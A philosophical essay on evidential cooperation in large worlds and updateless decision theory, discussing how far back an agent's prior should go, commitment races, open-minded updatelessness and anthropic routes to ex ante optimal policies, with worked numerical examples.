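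In the comparison with ECL, Alice's goods are the things she can do for other agents' values, and her customers are the agents who can influence her. Carol can influence Alice, so she has a reason to do what would lead Alice to help her. Alice "sells" to Carol, Carol to Bob, and Bob to Alice, so each of them both gives and receives help. An agent might also care especially about what Alice does because its prior makes Alice likely to exist. Alice should therefore give extra weight to agents who think *she* is likely to exist, and not necessarily to those she thinks are likely to exist. The comparison isn't exact. For example, an infinite line of agents could each help the next without anyone ever having to settle a debt, and agents who care about the whole universe often want some of the same things.

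Suppose the traders don't know how useful the goods are and can investigate. What they learn helps goods reach the people who want them most, which increases the total value of the trades. It also changes the market value of what each person brought, which only moves bargaining power from one person to another. If people have the same expectations beforehand, the prospect of this shift is neutral for anyone who doesn't mind risk and bad for anyone who dislikes risk. Finnveden suggests that the traders might do best to commit to their current beliefs about everyone's bargaining power, then investigate the goods and allocate them accordingly, though he says he hasn't shown this to be optimal.

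Alice benefits from knowing who can influence her, because she can then direct her help to them. She doesn't need to know whose help she would most like to receive, as long as the agents who might help her know. She has no reason to spend resources on evidence that would only show how strong each side's position is.

A single fact often has both effects. When the cake lovers learn that their machine makes vanilla, they learn who will enjoy the cake more and that the vanilla lover no longer needs the strawberry lover's cooperation to do well. They do better on average if they use the news only to decide who gets the cake, without resetting the weights. Two evidential agents would therefore commit on day one to keeping the weights, if their decisions about whether to commit were correlated enough.

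## How far back the updateless standpoint should go

The cake lovers could commit to equal weights on day one because they knew about the machine before they knew its flavour. People who hear about ECL as adults seldom have that chance. Suppose Nora has cared above all about reducing suffering since she was fifteen. At thirty she reads about ECL and finds it convincing. At forty she learns that distant partners will rarely have a good opportunity to reduce suffering, so a compromise with equal weights would probably do her values more harm than good. To judge the compromise from the updateless standpoint, she has to set aside some of what she knows, and it isn't obvious how much.

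### Three starting points

Gloor's CLR post describes updateless compromise as going back to a hypothetical "point of precommitment". He mentions two candidates: the time when the agent first understood decision theory well enough to see the benefits of updatelessness, and a "logical prior". The table compares them with the simplest case, a commitment that the agent really made.

| Starting point | What Nora sets aside at forty | What she has to do |
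|---|---|---|
| An actual commitment at thirty-one | what she has learned since | keep her word after finding out what it costs |
| Her first understanding of the argument at thirty | what she has learned since | work out what she would have promised, and act as if she had |
| A prior that precedes even logical knowledge | also what she could have found out by reasoning alone | assign probabilities to conclusions she has already reached |

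From the first two starting points, Nora judges the compromise by her own values, because she had already held them for fifteen years when she read about ECL. She sets aside only what she has learned about the prospects of those values.

A logical prior is harder to make sense of. An ordinary prior gives probabilities to things that could have turned out differently, such as the toss of a coin. A logical prior also covers things the agent hasn't worked out but that follow from what it already knows, such as whether the trillionth digit of π is even. How easily partners can serve a given set of values may partly be such a question, which Nora could have answered at fifteen if she had thought hard enough. Gloor admits he doesn't understand how such a prior would work.

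Even from this starting point, Nora could remember that she wants less suffering and set aside only her knowledge that partners can seldom help with it. Equal weights might then look good by her own values, as they did to the strawberry lover, which knew its tastes but not the flavour. But she needs a probability that suffering is hard to reduce, and it isn't clear what would make any figure correct. If she sets aside her values as well, she has to imagine a chooser who might have been anyone, which raises problems of weighting and common units.

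*Evidential cooperation in large worlds* argues that updatelessness strengthens the case for cooperation because it arguably makes the agents' situations more symmetrical, and evidential reasoners cooperate more readily when their situations are alike. This is one reason to go further back, since the less Nora takes into account about her own position, the more her decision resembles everyone else's.

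### Why honour a commitment one never made?

Oesterheld defends updatelessness by asking what an agent would have committed to. He thinks one general commitment is better than a separate one for every strange problem she might face. She would commit to deciding each future case in the way that looks best given what she knows when she makes the commitment. An evidential reasoner has reason to commit in this way even if the relevant coin has already landed, provided she doesn't yet know the result.

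The timing matters more for causal reasoners. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor relies on the agent's genes. Once the agent is born, committing to take one box can't affect the prediction. A causal reasoner would therefore favour taking one box only from an imagined standpoint before her own birth, while an evidential reasoner favours it from any standpoint.

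Most people have never made the general commitment, so Oesterheld appeals to what a careful reasoner would have done. Even if Nora accepts this hypothetical reasoner as a guide, she doesn't reach a standpoint that predates her values. If she had reasoned perfectly from the age of fifteen, she would have made her commitment then because she expected it to reduce suffering. To reach an earlier standpoint, she would have to count a commitment made before she wanted anything.

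Other defences of updatelessness don't require a past commitment, real or hypothetical. They hold that an act is rational if it belongs to the best policy, whether or not the agent ever had a chance to adopt that policy. Oesterheld points to several such defences but doesn't rely on them, because he finds them more complicated and not well established. They could in principle apply to Nora at forty. But because they don't depend on any actual moment of choice, they give her no date from which to take her prior, so she must choose it some other way.

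Consistency may not settle the matter. Martín Soto's post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* describes ordinary evidential and causal reasoners as unstable because they want to commit to paying before the toss but refuse afterwards. A commenter objected that an agent can foresee its refusal and plan around it. Such an agent never abandons a plan, so it is consistent without paying. Another commenter replied that this agent would still use any chance before the toss to turn itself into one that pays, so it doesn't endorse its own way of deciding.

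In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when agents keep their properties over time, and sketch some basic results for several versions of updateless decision theory. But if an agent wishes at a given time to keep or replace its way of deciding, that wish, like Oesterheld's commitment, supports being updateless about what the agent learns from then on.

### Gloor's objections

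Gloor finds the arguments for updatelessness intriguing but doubts that people should use it, especially in ECL. His first reason is that people may be psychologically unable to carry out an updateless compromise once they learn that they are on the losing side. This also matters for the evidential argument, because Nora's commitment is evidence about her partners only if it affects what she will do. If she would back out at forty, her promise at thirty-one is mainly evidence that others will also make promises and back out.

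He next objects that no true original position seems to be available, except for the extreme option of a logical prior. Even someone who has thought little about how value systems compare probably has a rough idea whether hers would do well under an updateless compromise. Nora may have suspected at thirty that most agents would find it easier to build things than to prevent suffering. If so, she was not truly ignorant at either of the dates in her own life.

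Gloor then argues that small differences of this kind can break the link between agents' decisions, because an agent that commits in the hope of winning can't count on those who expect to lose to commit too.

How small a difference is enough depends on how strong the link is. Suppose two agents consider a compromise under which one of them will give up 4 units so that the other gains 10. An agent whose chance of being the winner is *p* should commit if

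(its influence on the other) × *p* × 10 > (1 − *p*) × 4.

| Influence on the other agent | Chance of winning needed to make committing worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 100 percentage points | more than 29% |
| 50 percentage points | more than 44% |
| 40 percentage points | more than 50% |
| 20 percentage points | more than 67% |

If influence is complete, an agent with only a 40 per cent chance of winning should still commit. The agent with the 60 per cent chance should commit for the same reason, so its good feeling about its chances does no harm. If influence is 40 points or less, at most one of them has a good enough chance of winning to justify committing, and it can't expect the other, which has no such reason, to follow. In a large world, relative influence is what matters, and it is probably well short of complete. Gloor's objection is therefore strongest where the links are weak or the gains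 from the compromise are small compared with the sacrifice.

He adds that ECL is hard enough without another speculative consideration, but concedes that it might be reasonable to commit now to *having* committed, in case one concludes after further thought that a past commitment would have been rational. Nora could promise at thirty that, if she later decides she should have bound herself at thirty, she will act as if she had. This lets her think first without losing the benefits of an early commitment.

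Oesterheld gives the opposite advice, which is to become updateless before meeting information that could shift the weights. If Nora spends ten years deciding whether to be updateless, she may learn about the prospects of her values. In theory, Gloor's conditional promise protects her, because at forty she will still ask what would have been rational at thirty. But by then she will know what she would lose under each answer, and the philosophy is unsettled enough for her to find a respectable argument for the one under which she loses less. A firm commitment at thirty avoids this temptation, but she has to make it with the understanding she has then.

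### Different priors and early mistakes

How serious that drawback is depends on how much is left to learn. Soto sees a basic trade-off between learning and commitment. Suppose Omega bases counterfactual mugging on whether the trillionth digit of π is even. An agent who expects this has a reason not to let her choices depend on the digit. But the digit might be useful elsewhere, such as when a quiz host asks for it. If she knew exactly which situations were coming, she could commit to using the digit in the quiz and ignoring it with Omega. Usually she doesn't know, so she has to decide in advance which kinds of information her later actions may depend on.

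Soto argues that she can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding what to use, because the same problem arises for that decision. If her way of deciding depends on what she has learned, she has already lost the advantage of commitment, and if it doesn't, she is simply being updateless.

The danger is clearest in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one driver sees that the other has committed to going straight, her best response is to swerve. Each driver therefore has a reason to commit first, perhaps before even thinking about the other, since thinking might persuade her that the other won't give way. If both commit for this reason, they crash. Soto worries that an agent might bind itself in this way after three seconds of thought and never reconsider.

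In the comments, Soto agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky that updateless agents have no reason to fear information, but pointed out that such an agent's past self still has to choose how it will respond, and that this choice depends on its prior. Agents with different priors may therefore play incompatible policies, just as they might if they had different ideas of fairness. Soto thinks it unlikely that most superintelligent AI systems will be able to get behind roughly the same veil of ignorance and trade with one another.

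For ECL, different priors are a more serious problem than the race to commit. Distant agents can't observe one another, and if they can't predict one another either, a hasty threat won't influence anyone. But they still have to arrive independently at similar terms. Suppose Nora's prior treats suffering and art as equally likely to be the harder cause to serve, while a distant art lover's prior favours suffering. They may then choose different weights, just as clippers and staplers without a shared prior favoured different plans. Reasoning from the standpoint they had before their evidence makes them more alike only if they began with similar priors.

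Another commenter suggested updating on computations but not on observations. An agent who followed this rule would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and would lose only the possible gains from problems like the one with π. Soto doubted that there is a sharp line between the two kinds of information, and that all other agents would respect it. Under this rule, Nora would not use a logical prior, since she may use whatever she works out. But finding out what she values looks more like an observation than a computation, so the rule could require her to set aside her own values, which is harder to justify.

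### Revising the prior later

An agent might also keep its early standpoint but correct mistakes in it. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider agents who have never thought of some possibility, rather than just being uncertain about it. A *closed-minded* updateless agent sticks to its plan when a new possibility occurs to it. An *open-minded* one asks what prior it should have had at "time 0", when it became updateless, if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now, and then follows the policy that is best by that prior.

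Their example is a game of Chicken in which a predictor moves first. Alice loses 10 in a crash, 1 if she swerves after the predictor dares, and nothing if the predictor swerves and she dares. A normal predictor foresees her policy and swerves if she will dare whatever it does, so she plans to always dare. Then the predictor dares, and it occurs to her for the first time that some predictors might be crazy and dare no matter what. Let *c* be the probability she should have given to a crazy predictor at the start. Her original policy then has an expected value of −10*c*, while swerving whenever the predictor dares has a value of −1. The open-minded Alice therefore swerves if *c* is above one in ten.

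She still hasn't updated in the ordinary way. Suppose she decides that *c* should have been 5 per cent. The original policy then has a value of −0.5, so she dares, even though she can tell that she is about to crash into a crazy predictor, since a normal one would have swerved. An updating agent would swerve whatever the prior had been.

Open-mindedness makes Alice exploitable. If *c* is above one in ten, a normal predictor can dare in order to make her think of crazy predictors, and she will then swerve. Macé and colleagues show that no version of updatelessness can always be both safe from such exploitation and optimal by the revised prior. They prefer optimality. When a commenter on *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value, they replied that the agent gives up nothing by the prior it now thinks it should have had. When it committed, the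 agent knew that its awareness was limited, and it deferred to a later self who would see more.

This is close to Gloor's concession, since in both cases the later self works out what the earlier self should have promised. It also implies that if Nora had considered at thirty that suffering might be hard for partners to reduce, finding out that it is doesn't release her, because she has only learned which of two foreseen possibilities is true. If she had never considered it, she may revise her prior to include the possibility, but she still can't treat it as certain.

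There are no settled rules for this revision. One proposal is that when an agent thinks of a third hypothesis, the two old ones should keep their relative probabilities. Macé and colleagues cite critics who object that the new idea may itself be evidence for one of the old hypotheses. *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* (2022) applies the standard arguments about how to respond to new evidence to new awareness, and finds that they support several different rules, some of which seem too weak and others too strong.

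According to a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, the original idea also allowed agents to revise their priors by reflecting on how to set them. If that reflection led everyone to a single objective prior, it would remove Soto's problem of conflicting fair deals, but nobody has shown that such a prior exists. Soto therefore sees open-mindedness as a way to look for safer partial commitments, but not as a way to remove the basic trade-off. A commenter defended it more strongly, arguing that open-minded updatelessness can itself recommend stopping when the agent knows of a specific reason why staying open-minded would be harmful, and that without such a reason the agent has no good reason to stop.

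Macé and colleagues leave open whether agents should also be open-minded about their values. Their time 0 is the moment when the agent becomes updateless, and Nora already had her values by then.

### Reaching the best policy while updating

Agents may not have to disregard anything if they are unsure where they are. Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem works by simulating the agent. She can't tell whether she is the real agent or the simulation, and gives each a probability of one half. If she is in the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the $1 million. If she is real, it loses her $1,000. A causal reasoner who cares about the real agent's money therefore expects one box to be better by

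0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

The same reasoning works for counterfactual mugging if Omega simulates her on heads to see what she would do on tails. When she sees tails, she is equally likely to be the real agent after tails or the simulated one after heads. Paying is therefore worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. This is the same as its value before the toss, even though she has updated on everything she knows.

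Cooper and colleagues ask how far this approach extends when nobody is running simulations. In their model, other parts of the world depend on the agent's policy, and she treats herself as possibly being one of them. They prove that if this dependence is differentiable, there are always beliefs she could hold about which instance she is that support the policy that is best in advance. If she holds those beliefs and expects to follow the policy, she sees no causal benefit in departing from it.

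Other policies can pass this test as well. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora, who decides twice, with a drug wiping her memory in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora cooperates each time with probability 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³. Dorothea can treat this as if Theodora ran three simulations of her on each occasion, then did what most of them did with probability 5/6 and the opposite otherwise. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so she gives herself a one in seven chance of being real. Three policies are then acceptable:

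| Dorothea cooperates with probability | Her expected utility in advance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last policy is the best available to her, but the middle one is the worst. Both pass because the test covers only small changes of policy, and at 0.36 a small change makes almost no difference. So the right beliefs about where she might be allow Dorothea to choose well but don't guarantee it.

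The approach fails in some problems where the dependence can jump, as when a predictor reacts only once the probability of some action passes a threshold. In these problems, no reasonable beliefs of this kind make the best policy acceptable. The approach also requires the agent to be willing to identify with things she can see are unlike her. For example, if twins wear shoes of different colours and each rules out being the other because of this, they may fail to reach the policy that is best in advance. Soto adds that an agent who reasons this way is still unsure how its choice affects other agents' reasoning, and may still have strategic reasons not to find out.

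For an agent that knows its own values, the most important limit is that the model gives it one fixed utility function, so "best in advance" means best by its current values. Suppose the coin in counterfactual mugging decides whether the agent is a clipper or a stapler. A clipper that might be in Omega's simulation knows that agreeing to give up a paperclip may cause Omega to make 100 real staples. It still has no reason to agree, because it wants paperclips whether or not it is in the simulation.
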